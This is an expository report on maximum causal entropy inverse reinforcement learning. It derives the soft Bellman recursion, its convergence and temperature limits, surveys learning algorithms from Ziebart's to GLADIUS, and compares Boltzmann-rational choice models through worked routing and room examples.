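Here F(S, A) is the list of feature totals along a path, and μ_E is again the demonstrator's feature expectations. If the features add up over time steps and the process is Markov, the solution depends only on the current state. Lagrange's method gives it the form

P(a | s) ∝ exp(E[later reward | s, a] + E[surprise of later actions | s, a])

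"Later reward" includes the reward for action a. As in the path model, the rewards are linear in the features, with the multipliers θ as weights, but both averages over chance are now inside the exponential. After the driver commits to the bridge or the crossing, she has no further choices, so the second term is zero and only the average reward matters. In longer problems, the second term depends on the policy at later states, so one computes the policy recursively, working backwards from the end.

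Lagrange's method needs some care here because, as Gleave and Toyer note, the problem is not convex in general when the unknowns are the separate probabilities πₜ(a | s). The chance of reaching a later state depends on a product of earlier action probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences. The feature expectations are linear in these probabilities and the causal entropy is concave, so the standard duality argument applies under two conditions.

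The first condition is that some policy can satisfy the constraints, which can easily fail when they are computed from sampled outcomes. Suppose the driver takes the crossing on ten mornings and finds the barrier up on seven of them. Her average reward is +1.2, but every policy in the model averages 0, so none can match hers. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this problem by computing both sides of the constraint with the given transition probabilities. The observer would count how often the driver chose the crossing and credit each choice with its expected reward under the model instead of the reward she received.

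The second condition is full support, meaning the solution gives every available action a positive probability. A driver who always takes the fastest road violates this condition. As in the path model, allowing the averages to differ from the observed averages by a small ε restores the exponential form.

When every transition is deterministic, the transition entropy is zero, so the causal entropy equals the Shannon entropy of the path. For a fixed starting state, the 2010 problem is then the same as the 2008 problem. The four-route commute is an example. With the fitted weights, the motorway has a total reward of −8.6. Driving to the junction leads to an average total of −8.1, and the choice there has an entropy of 0.99, which together give an exponent of about −7.1. This is 1.5 higher than the motorway's, so the junction is about 4.6 times as likely, which agrees with the path model's 82%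 and 18%. Ziebart and colleagues used a deterministic road network for Pittsburgh, so it did not reveal the error in the 2008 approximation.

### The worst-case guarantee

The path model's worst-case justification, which scores a forecaster by the log-loss −log P, carries over to sequential choices. The forecaster now announces probabilities before each action, using only what has happened so far, and the losses add up over the trip. If the forecaster's probabilities are P̂ and the demonstrator's are P, the best worst case is

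min over P̂, max over P, of −Σ P(a, s) log P̂(a‖s)

where P may be any behaviour with the observed feature expectations, and the sum runs over all sequences of states and actions. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the causal-entropy model attains this minimum. Their printed formula omits the minus sign, without which the forecaster would be looking for the largest loss. Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, print the loss with the correct sign.

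A forecaster who announced the path model's probabilities had the same expected loss against every driver with the same average features. Gleave and Toyer show that this also holds for the causal-entropy model, provided that the demonstrator faces the same transition probabilities as the model. It follows that no other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss. One demonstrator with the observed feature expectations behaves exactly as the model predicts, and the forecaster's expected loss against her is the model's causal entropy, H\*. The loss is therefore H\* against every demonstrator with those feature expectations. Any other forecast would have an expected loss of at least H\* against the demonstrator who matches the model, because on average no forecast scores better than the true probabilities.

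Chen and Ziebart reach the equivalent conclusion by exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum. Their result is for the reverse task, in which the policy is known and the forecaster has to learn how the system responds to it.

In the railway example, every driver averages 0 whatever share of her trips uses the crossing, so the constraint rules out nobody. Forecasting a 0.5 chance of the crossing gives a loss of 0.69 per trip against every driver. The 2008 approximation's forecast of 0.91 gives a loss of 2.40 per trip against a driver who always takes the bridge, but only 0.09 against one who always takes the crossing. The guarantee limits the damage from a badly chosen forecast, but someone with a good hunch about a particular driver can do better.

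Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), presents the approach as combining this guarantee with the performance guarantee from feature matching. Neither guarantee requires the inferred weights to be the demonstrator's real ones, but both assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities. If the barrier is actually up 80% of the time, an observer who assumes even odds can match the wrong averages and misread a sensible preference for the crossing.

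### Simulated pursuers, mechanics and helicopters

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 model against the earlier, approximate treatment of chance in a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. A move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. The demonstrations came from policies that were optimal for a randomly drawn planning horizon, with five runs of 40 steps for training and one for testing. Across six versions of the game, the causal-entropy model predicted the agents' actions consistently better than the earlier approach. The simulated agents planned with the correct odds, so the comparison measures how much accuracy the approximation loses when demonstrators understand the risks they face, and people who misjudge the odds would be a harder test.

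In another simulation, the demonstrator also lacked facts that could never be observed directly. A mechanic had to get a car to start by testing and replacing parts without knowing which had failed. The causal-entropy model conditioned each action on the test results and repairs so far, and its features were cost to the owner, profit for the mechanic and time. It outperformed a model that counted how often each action had followed each situation, even when the simpler model had ten times as much training data.

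The helicopter experiment instead tested whether the inferred reward is good enough to control a machine. Ziebart and colleagues used a simulator in which the helicopter's motion was linear in its state and controls, with random disturbances. The penalty for a flight was quadratic, so being twice as far from the hovering point was four times as bad. The optimal controller for such problems has an exact formula. The researchers added noise to the actions of the optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each.

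They then inferred one cost function from these flights with the causal-entropy model and another with maximum margin planning, the method of Ratliff and colleagues. For each cost function, they computed the optimal controller and measured its flights by the true cost. The maximum-margin controller performed poorly. Ziebart and colleagues attribute this to there being no cost function whose optimal flight matches the features of the noisy demonstrations. The causal-entropy controller had a lower average cost than the demonstrations.

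This improvement depends on the quadratic cost. In a linear system with quadratic costs, the causal-entropy policy takes the optimal controller for the inferred cost and adds zero-mean random noise to its actions. The noisy policy matches the demonstrations' features, so it has the same true cost as they do. Removing the noise makes the helicopter's deviations smaller on average, which lowers any cost that penalises squared deviations. For other kinds of reward, feature matching guarantees the demonstrator's performance only for the random policy, and an optimal policy for the inferred reward could do worse than the demonstrator. The experiment also gave the method the right family of cost functions, and the errors in the demonstrations were random noise.

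The same principle extends to many interacting agents. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, used it to compute equilibrium strategies in sequential games. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, apply it to populations so large that each individual responds only to the overall distribution of the others' states. They evaluate behaviour by its long-run average reward, without discounting, so they cannot use the usual argument that each sweep shrinks the error by the discount factor γ. Instead, they subtract a component that all the transition distributions share. The remaining probabilities sum to less than 1, which shrinks the error much as discounting would. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered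 policies closely matched those that had generated the data.

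## The soft Bellman recursion and the learning algorithm

In the causal-entropy model, the exponent for each action is the average later reward plus the average surprise of later actions. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing these averages by listing every possible future would involve exponentially many paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this with a recursion much like value iteration.

### Deriving the recursion

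Let Q(s, a) be the sum of the two averages, and let V(s) be the logarithm of the number that makes the probabilities in state s sum to 1. Neither letter has a star, because Q\* and V\* stand for the ordinary optimal values. The policy is then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Everything that follows action a starts at the next state s′ with some action a′. It consists of the surprise of a′ itself plus the rewards and surprises that Q(s′, a′) already covers. With a discount factor γ on both rewards and surprises,

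Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′)]

The formula for the policy says that −log π(a′ | s′) equals V(s′) − Q(s′, a′). Substituting this cancels Q(s′, a′) and leaves V(s′), whichever action a′ the driver takes. An action with a low value is rarer and so more surprising, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, the result is a pair of equations:

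Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. This is the soft Bellman recursion, and its solutions are called soft values. The first equation has the same form as in ordinary planning. In the second, log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the maximum. Ziebart and colleagues note that putting the maximum back turns the procedure into ordinary value iteration.

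Log-sum-exp is close to the maximum when one option's value is much higher than the rest. For values of 10 and 0 it gives 10.00005. For two values of 10 it gives 10.69, because a second equally good option adds log 2. Ziebart and colleagues call this operation "softmax", but most later work uses that name for the probabilities. In this report, "the softmax formula" means the rule that gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

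### A bridge that sometimes closes

A driver can take a road, for a reward of −2, or a bridge, for a reward of −1. The bridge is closed with probability 0.2. If she finds it closed, she can wait at the gate, which adds a further −2 to her reward, or take a detour, which adds a further −3. Rewards are not discounted.

The calculation starts at the closed gate, the last place where she has a choice:

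V(gate) = log(e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ −1.687

She waits with probability exp(−2 + 1.687), or about 0.73. At the start, the bridge leads to the gate one time in five and otherwise straight to work, where the value is zero:

Q(bridge) = −1 + 0.2 × (−1.687) + 0.8 × 0 ≈ −1.337

The road has value −2, so the softmax formula gives the bridge a probability of 0.66. The start has value log(e^(−1.337) + e⁻²), or about −0.92.

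In ordinary value iteration, the driver would always wait at the gate, and the bridge and the start would both have value −1 − 0.2 × 2 = −1.4. The soft value is higher than this, and even higher than the reward of −1 for a trip on which the bridge is open. It therefore cannot be a prediction of the driver's average reward, and something other than reward must account for the difference.

### The entropy bonus

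The difference is entropy. Let q be any set of probabilities over the actions in state s. Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s), the average action value under q plus the entropy of q is

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + H(q) = V(s) − Σ q(a) log(q(a) / π(a | s))

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the softmax probabilities π, which is zero if q equals π and positive otherwise. V(s) is therefore the highest total of average value and entropy that any probabilities can achieve, and only the softmax probabilities achieve it.

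Applying this at every state shows that the policy also solves a problem that doesn't involve demonstrations. It maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards plus, at each step, the entropy of the choice. Three policies for the bridge illustrate the trade-off between reward and entropy.

| Policy | Average cost | Entropy of choices | Reward plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest option | 1.40 | 0 | −1.40 |
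| Softmax formula with soft values | 1.64 | 0.72 | −0.92 |
| Equal chances at every choice | 1.75 | 0.76 | −0.99 |

Gleave and Toyer describe the method as modelling a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising. This allows suboptimal actions to be treated as random mistakes. The equivalence is mathematical and does not imply that drivers value randomness.

### Convergence

A trip over the bridge involves at most two choices, so one can work backwards from the last. A task with no fixed end has no last step, so soft value iteration starts from a guess for every Q(s, a) and repeats the update, as ordinary value iteration does. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that this converges whenever γ is below 1.

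The proof compares two guesses, Q₁ and Q₂, that differ by at most Δ for any state and action. Each exponential exp Q₁(s′, a′) then lies between e^(−Δ) and e^Δ times exp Q₂(s′, a′). The sums over actions obey the same limits, so their logarithms differ by at most Δ. Averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference, and the rewards are the same for both guesses, so they cancel. The factor γ then shrinks whatever difference remains. If B stands for one sweep of the recursion,

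max |BQ₁ − BQ₂| ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|

where each maximum is over all states and actions. A map with this property is called a γ-contraction in the maximum norm. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the recursion has exactly one bounded solution, and after k sweeps the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial one.

The contraction property of ordinary value iteration holds for the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any state, but can fail for the Euclidean norm. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that covers econometric models with the same equations, states the property for the Euclidean norm. Suppose four states all lead to the first, and two guesses at the values differ by 1 in that state alone. After one sweep with γ = 0.9, they differ by 0.9 in all four states, so the Euclidean distance has grown from 1 to 1.8. The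 largest difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.9, as the proof requires.

Convergence can still be slow. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes up to 90 sweeps for γ = 0.95 and 459 for γ = 0.99. Soft policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds. Each round solves exactly for the value of the current policy, including its entropy, then updates the policy with the softmax formula. Rawat and Rust identify this as Newton's method. Its drawback is that every round requires solving a system of linear equations with one equation per state.

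The proof gives no guarantee when γ = 1. In the network where every junction offers an exit to work and two side streets with reward −c each, the recursion becomes V = log(1 + 2 exp(V − c)). This has a finite solution only if c exceeds log 2, the same condition under which the path model's sum converges.

### Temperature limits

So far, each extra unit of value has multiplied an action's odds by e. An inverse temperature β makes this sensitivity adjustable:

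π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

The entropy bonus is then multiplied by 1/β. Multiplying both soft values by β gives the original recursion with rewards of βr, so doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward weight. A method that learns the weights can therefore leave β at 1. The table shows the bridge example for several values of β.

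| β | Waits at closed gate | Takes bridge | Average cost | Soft value at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 53% | 1.73 | infinite |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 1.64 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.55 | −1.26 |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 1.43 | −1.39 |
| infinity | 100% | 100% | 1.40 | −1.40 |

As β grows, log-sum-exp approaches the maximum, so the soft values approach the ordinary optimal values and the probability of choosing an optimal action approaches 1. Actions that tie for best may still have different probabilities, because one may have more optimal continuations than another.

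As β approaches zero, costs stop mattering and only entropy counts. The limit is a uniform distribution over actions, as Rawat and Rust describe it, if every state offers the same number of actions. Here the bridge may lead to a second choice and the road does not, so the policy chooses the bridge 53% of the time. The soft value grows without limit because the entropy bonus is multiplied by 1/β.

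A simple bound covers the values in between. Log-sum-exp is never below the largest of its inputs. It also exceeds the largest by at most the logarithm of how many inputs there are, because no exponential in the sum is bigger than the largest. With |A| actions and inverse temperature β, this excess is at most log|A|/β in a single step. The excess then builds up over later steps. Let D be the greatest amount by which the soft value exceeds the optimal value in any state. Each action value then exceeds Q\* by at most γD, and taking log-sum-exp adds at most another log|A|/β:

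D ≤ γD + log|A|/β, and therefore D ≤ log|A| / (β(1 − γ))

The bound is exact when all actions are equally good everywhere. With two actions, γ = 0.95 and β = 1, it is about 13.9. Rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 20 at that discount factor, so a soft value can be mostly entropy.

The bound also limits how far the modelled demonstrator's expected return can fall below the optimum. Her expected return plus the entropy bonus equals the soft value, which is at least the optimal value, so the shortfall is at most the bonus. For the bridge at β = 1, the shortfall is 0.24 and the bonus is 0.72.

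### One learning step

Computing soft values assumes a known reward function. Learning the reward requires comparing the model's behaviour with the demonstrator's, which takes a second pass in the opposite direction, forward in time. This pass starts with the probability of each starting state and uses the policy and the transition probabilities to compute the probabilities of later states.

In the bridge example, the only feature is cost and its weight is θ = −1. The driver takes the road with probability 0.340 and the bridge with probability 0.660. She meets a closed gate on a fifth of her bridge trips, so she waits with probability 0.096 and takes the detour with probability 0.035. Her expected cost is

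0.340 × 2 + 0.660 × 1 + 0.096 × 2 + 0.035 × 3 ≈ 1.64

Suppose the demonstrators take the bridge on five trips out of six and always wait when it is closed, for an average cost of 1.5. As in the path model, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed average minus the expected one, so it is 1.5 − 1.640 = −0.14. With a step size of 1, the weight on cost moves from −1 to −1.14, which lowers the model's expected cost from 1.640 to 1.627.

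Further steps move the weight to about −2.86, where the expected cost is 1.5. With a step size of 10, seven steps bring the weight within 0.01 of its final value. The fitted model takes the bridge on 85% of trips, close to the demonstrators' 83%. It also takes the detour at 5% of closed gates, whereas the demonstrators never take it there.

Gleave and Toyer explain why the gradient has this form. Changing a weight changes V(s) by the average of the changes in Q(s, a), weighted by the policy. Following this through all later steps shows that the derivative of the starting value with respect to a weight is the expected total of that feature. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

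L(θ) = θ · μ_E − V(start)

so the soft value takes the place that log Z(θ) had in the path model. In the example, L rises from −0.58 at θ = −1 to −0.46 at θ = −2.86. The formula is exact if the outcomes in the demonstrations occur with the model's transition probabilities. In a finite sample this is only approximately true.

### The full algorithm and its computing cost

The algorithm below handles a fixed horizon of T steps. Once the demonstrator reaches work, she has a single action with reward zero, because a second action would add spurious entropy at every remaining step.

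```
given: transition probabilities P, starting distribution P0,
       features φ(s,a), demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E,
       horizon T, discount factor γ, step size α

θ ← 0
repeat
    # backward pass: soft values and policy
    V[T](s) ← 0 for every s
    for t = T−1 down to 0, for every s and a:
        Q[t](s,a)  ← θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V[t+1](s')
        V[t](s)    ← log Σ_a exp Q[t](s,a)
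        π[t](a|s)  ← exp(Q[t](s,a) − V[t](s))

    # forward pass: expected features
    D(s) ← P0(s) for every s;  μ ← 0
    for t = 0 to T−1:
        μ     ← μ + γ^t Σ_s,a D(s) π[t](a|s) φ(s,a)
        D(s') ← Σ_s,a D(s) π[t](a|s) P(s'|s,a) for every s'

    # change the weights
    θ ← θ + α (μ_E − μ)
until every entry of μ_E − μ is close to zero
return θ and π
```

A program should subtract the largest Q from all the Qs at a state before taking exponentials, and add it back after taking the logarithm. Otherwise, a state with a value of −1,000 produces exponentials that a computer rounds to zero.

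If any state can follow any other, each step of the backward pass takes about |S|²|A| operations for |S| states and |A| actions. The forward pass takes about as long, so each weight update takes roughly 2T|S|²|A| operations, plus a smaller number to add up the features. Sparse networks need far fewer operations because the number depends on how many transitions are possible. In the Pittsburgh road network, a segment leads to only about three others on average. Rawat and Rust cite 2024 work on Google Maps as the largest published application they know of, with 110 million trips and 360 million reward parameters.

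A reward function that large is rarely linear in a short list of features. The algorithm can use a neural network instead if the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces the features in both averages. The likelihood is then no longer concave, and Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

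### Sampling and adversarial methods

Both passes visit every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten variables with 20 values each give about 10 trillion states. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) use this size as the threshold for calling a method scalable. A complete table of states is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

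Guided cost learning, introduced in 2016, replaced the forward pass with samples. It represents the reward as a neural network and samples trajectories from a policy that is trained for only a few rounds after each change to the reward. Because this policy lags behind the reward, the method reweights its trajectories. For example, if the policy picks the commuter's four routes equally often while the current model gives the high street a probability of 42%, each sampled high-street trip counts 0.42/0.25 = 1.68 times. The weighted average of the sampled features approximates the expected features, but it is unreliable if the policy rarely produces trajectories to which the model gives high probability. Kang notes that the variance of such trajectory weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

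Gleave and Toyer classify guided cost learning as an approximation to the path model, suited to transitions that are unknown but deterministic. When transitions are random, guided cost learning can give too much probability to lucky outcomes, as the path model does.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, replaced the comparison of features with a classifier. The classifier learns to separate the demonstrator's state–action pairs from the learner's, and the learner's policy trains on the classifier's output until the two are indistinguishable. For a fixed policy, the ideal classifier's output is

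D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the learner visit the pair. The classifier thus approximates a ratio of visit frequencies, using only samples. When the frequencies match, its output is one half everywhere, so it contains no information about the reward.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which followed a year later, gave the classifier a form from which one can extract a reward:

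D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

Here f is the sum of a candidate reward and a term for the change in value between s and s′. The log-odds of the classifier's output are f − log π(a | s). A policy that maximises their expected total therefore maximises f plus the entropy bonus, as in soft value iteration. Kang shows that the classifier's gradient matches the causal-entropy gradient only if samples from the current policy approximate the distribution that f implies, which they may do poorly early in training. Whether the extracted reward remains valid in a new environment depends on further restrictive conditions.

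### Learning action values directly

Another group of methods starts with the action values instead of the reward. For any function Q, the recursion can be solved for the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

IQ-Learn (2021) trains a neural network for Q and defines the reward by this formula. Kang shows that the main part of its objective is the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the softmax formula. This makes the method simple, because there is no inner planning problem to solve. However, the likelihood depends only on differences between action values in the same state. If drivers at a closed gate wait 73% of the time, then waiting must be worth 1 unit more than the detour. Values of −2 for waiting and −3 for the detour fit, as do 0 and −1. IQ-Learn chooses among such pairs by penalizing large rewards, so the reward it learns depends partly on the penalty.

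GLADIUS, the method that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain propose, instead requires the reward of one action in each state to be known. In the bridge example, let the known costs be 1 for the bridge and 2 for waiting, and suppose that the choice frequencies come from the model with θ = −1. The soft values then follow:

1. The gate's value is V(gate) = −2 − log 0.73 ≈ −1.69.
2. The average value of the states that follow the bridge in the data is about −0.34, because one trip in five meets a closed gate. This gives Q(bridge) ≈ −1.34.
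3. The start's value is V(start) = −1.34 − log 0.66 ≈ −0.92.
4. The road's value is Q(road) = −0.92 + log 0.34 ≈ −2, so the road costs 2.

The same reasoning at the gate gives a cost of 3 for the detour. The probability that the bridge is closed affects the calculation only through the trips in the data.

For large problems, GLADIUS fits these relations with neural networks. Its objective adds the negative log-likelihood of the actions to the squared error in the first line of the recursion, evaluated only for the actions with known rewards. But each recorded trip includes only one next state. After the bridge, the next state's value is −1.69 on a fifth of trips and 0 on the rest, so even the correct Q has an average squared error of about 0.46. Minimising this error directly would push the gate's value towards zero and so understate how much a closed gate lowers the value of a trip.

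GLADIUS removes the bias with a second network that predicts the average value of the next state. The squared error of its predictions estimates the variance caused by random transitions, and the method subtracts γ² times this variance from the first network's squared error. Training alternates between the two networks. The final reward estimate is Q minus γ times the second network's prediction, so the method doesn't need an explicit model of the transitions.

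Kang and colleagues prove that the error in Q has two parts, one that falls in proportion to N^(−1/2) for N observations and one that falls in proportion to T^(−1/4) for T training steps. Halving both parts takes four times as much data and sixteen times as many training steps. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true values and that their gradients meet certain conditions, which Kang and colleagues verify for suitable linear models and for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values. In simulations of a standard problem about when to replace bus engines, and of a version with a much larger state space, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods. These simulations show that the computation works, but they don't test whether real managers choose by the softmax formula.

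Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt that first estimates the policy from observed choice frequencies. Under a fixed policy, the soft action value is the weights θ times the expected future features, plus the expected future surprise. Neither expectation depends on the weights, so the method estimates both once from recorded transitions instead of solving the recursion again for every trial value of θ. It approximates them with combinations of chosen basis functions, and a poor choice distorts the result. A correction makes the estimated weights less sensitive to sampling errors from the earlier stages.

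Nguyen's neural network efficient estimator, also from 2025, keeps an explicit transition model and approximates the value function with a network. It maximises the likelihood minus a penalty for violating the soft Bellman recursion, so the recursion holds only approximately. In 2026, Oğuz and Bray reformulated the recursion to avoid solving it inside the learning loop, and reported that estimation was up to a thousand times faster, even with neural-network rewards.

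Adversarial methods are also still used. Lee and colleagues (2026) applied one to readers of serialised fiction, with each chapter's text as part of the state. A reader's expectations about the next chapter would be hard to specify as transition probabilities, so the method learned from observed reading sequences instead. The researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero to fix the level of the rewards.

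## Three choice models called Boltzmann-rational

Soft values are only one of the quantities to which researchers apply the softmax formula, and the name "Boltzmann-rational" does not settle which one they mean. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for choices based on Q\*, the value of an action if every later choice is optimal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it mainly for choices among whole paths. With an inverse temperature of β, the three models are:

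- Q\* model: P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(βQ\*(s, a))
- causal-entropy model: P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the soft value
- path model: P(path) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the path)

All three models give the same probabilities for a single choice with nothing after it. The probabilities can differ when more choices follow, because each model assumes something different about how the person expects to behave later.

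In the Q\* model, a driver values the road to the junction as if she were certain to take the best route from there. When she reaches the junction, she applies the softmax again and often takes a worse route, yet she plans the next day's trip on the same assumption. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as an optimisation error. In the causal-entropy model, the driver's values already account for her later randomness, including both the reward she loses through it and the entropy bonus. In the path model, she picks a whole route at the outset. Its route probabilities differ from those of the causal-entropy model only when chance events intervene, as at the railway crossing.

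### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The Q\* model entered the field through Bayesian statistics. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead of looking for a single best one. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function r and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under r:

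P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) × Π [exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))]

The product runs over the observed choices, the sum runs over the actions available at each one, and the Q\* values are for reward r. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the choices are independent given the Q\* values.

Suppose a minute costs the commuter 1 and a turn costs her either 1 or 2. An observer of her ten trips considers both turn costs equally likely and sets β to 0.25. If a turn costs 1, the Q\* model predicts that she takes the motorway on 27% of trips and, at the junction, chooses the high street and the back streets 42% of the time each. If a turn costs 2, it predicts that she takes the motorway on 38% of trips and, at the junction, chooses the high street 63% of the time and the back streets 23%. The recorded trips are about 2.5 times as probable if a turn costs 1, so the probability of that cost rises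 from 50% to 72%. The observer remains uncertain because ten trips are weak evidence.

When there are too many candidate rewards to list, Bayesian methods usually sample them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a small change to the current reward and accepts or rejects it according to how it affects the product above. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) points out that every proposal requires solving for Q\* again, which typically limits these methods to rewards with a few features.

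The prior helps choose among possible explanations of the observed behaviour, as entropy does in other methods. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell prefer the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals, and that Ramachandran and Amir showed this amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Such a prior favours rewards that are zero in most places. The observer can also replace the Q\* model without changing the rest of the method. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions one alternative, in which the demonstrator acts optimally except on rare occasions.

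### Three equal routes and label bias

When Ziebart and colleagues introduced the path model, they contrasted it with the Q\* model in a small example. Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same reward. Two share their first step, and the third leaves A by a different road.

In the Q\* model, both first steps have the same value, so the driver takes each half the time. After the shared step, she chooses equally between the two routes that follow, so the separate route gets 50% of her trips and the other two get 25% each. In the path model, routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, so each gets a third. The causal-entropy model also gives each route a third, because at β = 1 the later choice between two equal routes adds log 2 to the value of the shared step, which makes it twice as likely as the other first step.

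Ziebart and colleagues call the uneven split label bias, a term from work on models that label sequences, such as the words in a sentence. This happens because the Q\* model makes probabilities sum to 1 separately at each junction, so it compares a route only with the alternatives at that junction, not with routes that branched off earlier. The split also depends on the direction of travel. If the two routes that share a start meet again only at B, the return trip begins with three separate roads, and the same model gives each route a probability of one third.

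Label bias can even make the best routes the least likely. Suppose the two routes with the shared start are each better than the separate route by 0.5. At β = 1, the driver in the Q\* model takes the shared step 62% of the time, so each of the better routes has a probability of 31% and the worse one has 38%. The path model gives 38% to each of the better routes and 23% to the worse one.

The choice model also affects the inferred reward. If a driver takes each route on a third of her trips, an observer using the path model concludes that the routes are equally good. An observer using the Q\* model concludes that the two routes with the shared start are each better than the third by log 2, or about 0.69.

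Whether a third each is the right prediction depends on the roads. If the two routes differ only in the last hundred metres, a driver may well regard them as one route, which makes 50, 25 and 25 per cent the more sensible prediction.

### A room with more exits

Counting routes can also lead to odd predictions. Suppose a person chooses between two rooms. Room A has one exit, with a reward of 1, and Room B has four exits, each with a reward of 0. She cares only about the rewards and knows all of this before she chooses.

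The best that room B can offer is 0, so the Q\* model compares 1 with 0 and, at β = 1, has her enter room B with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. In the causal-entropy model, room A has a soft value of 1 and room B has

log(e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁰) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

She therefore enters room B with probability 4/(4 + e), or about 0.60. She is more likely to choose room B, even though every option in it gives zero reward, because it has more options than the other room.

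For other values of β, room B has a soft value of (log 4)/β. The two rooms tie at β = log 4, and above that she prefers room A. But a higher β only raises the number of worthless exits needed to reverse her preference. Room B needs more than e^β of them, so at β = 3 it needs at least 21.

| Model, with β = 1 | Separate route, of three equal routes | Room B | Railway crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* model | 50% | 27% | 50% |
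| Causal-entropy model | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Path model | 33% | 60% | 91% |

The last entry uses the 2008 approximation for random transitions. None of the three models gives the most natural answer in every column.

An observer who assumes the wrong model can get even the order of the rewards wrong. Suppose the person follows the causal-entropy model and so enters room A 40% of the time. An observer who assumes the Q\* model would infer that the exit in room A is worth 0.39 less than an exit in room B, although it is worth 1 more. If instead the person follows the Q\* model and the observer assumes soft values, the observer gets the order right but estimates the difference as 2.39 rather than 1.

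### When a taste for many options is plausible

Having more options helps if the person will learn something about them before she chooses. Suppose the reward at every exit is 2 above or 2 below its average each day, with equal probability and independently of the others, and she sees the day's rewards only after entering a room. Room A still averages 1. In room B, the best of the four exits is worth 2 unless all four are below average, which happens one time in sixteen, so the room averages 1.75 and she should choose it. If the rewards vary by only 1 in each direction, room B averages 0.875 and room A is better.

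Rawat and Rust give the entropy bonus a similar meaning in the economic models they survey, where it equals the average of rewards that the person sees but the observer does not. They find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of her own policy without such hidden rewards. The explanation can also work for a population whose members have different favourites. A district with four restaurants may attract more diners than one with a single slightly better restaurant, even if no diner values variety. But both versions need the options to differ in ways that matter to someone. If the hidden rewards of the four exits in room B always rise and fall together, the extra three exits add no value.

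Another defence of the bonus is that people avoid plans that are easy to get wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with changes, which is slightly faster if she makes every connection. She may prefer the direct train if she knows she might make a mistake, and the paper suggests that the entropy bonus roughly captures this reasoning.

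That depends on how the observer counts actions. Suppose every ten minutes of travel lowers the reward by 1. The direct train takes 52 minutes. The other route has one change and takes 50 minutes, or 60 if the traveler dawdles and misses the connection. At β = 1, she dawdles 27% of the time, so this route averages 52.7 minutes.

| Value that the traveller uses at the start | Route with a change | Direct train | Takes direct train |
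|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* | −5.00 | −5.20 | 45% |
| Average reward, given her later mistakes | −5.27 | −5.20 | 52% |
| Soft value | −4.69 | −5.20 | 37% |
| Soft value, with two identical seats on the direct train | −4.69 | −4.51 | 54% |

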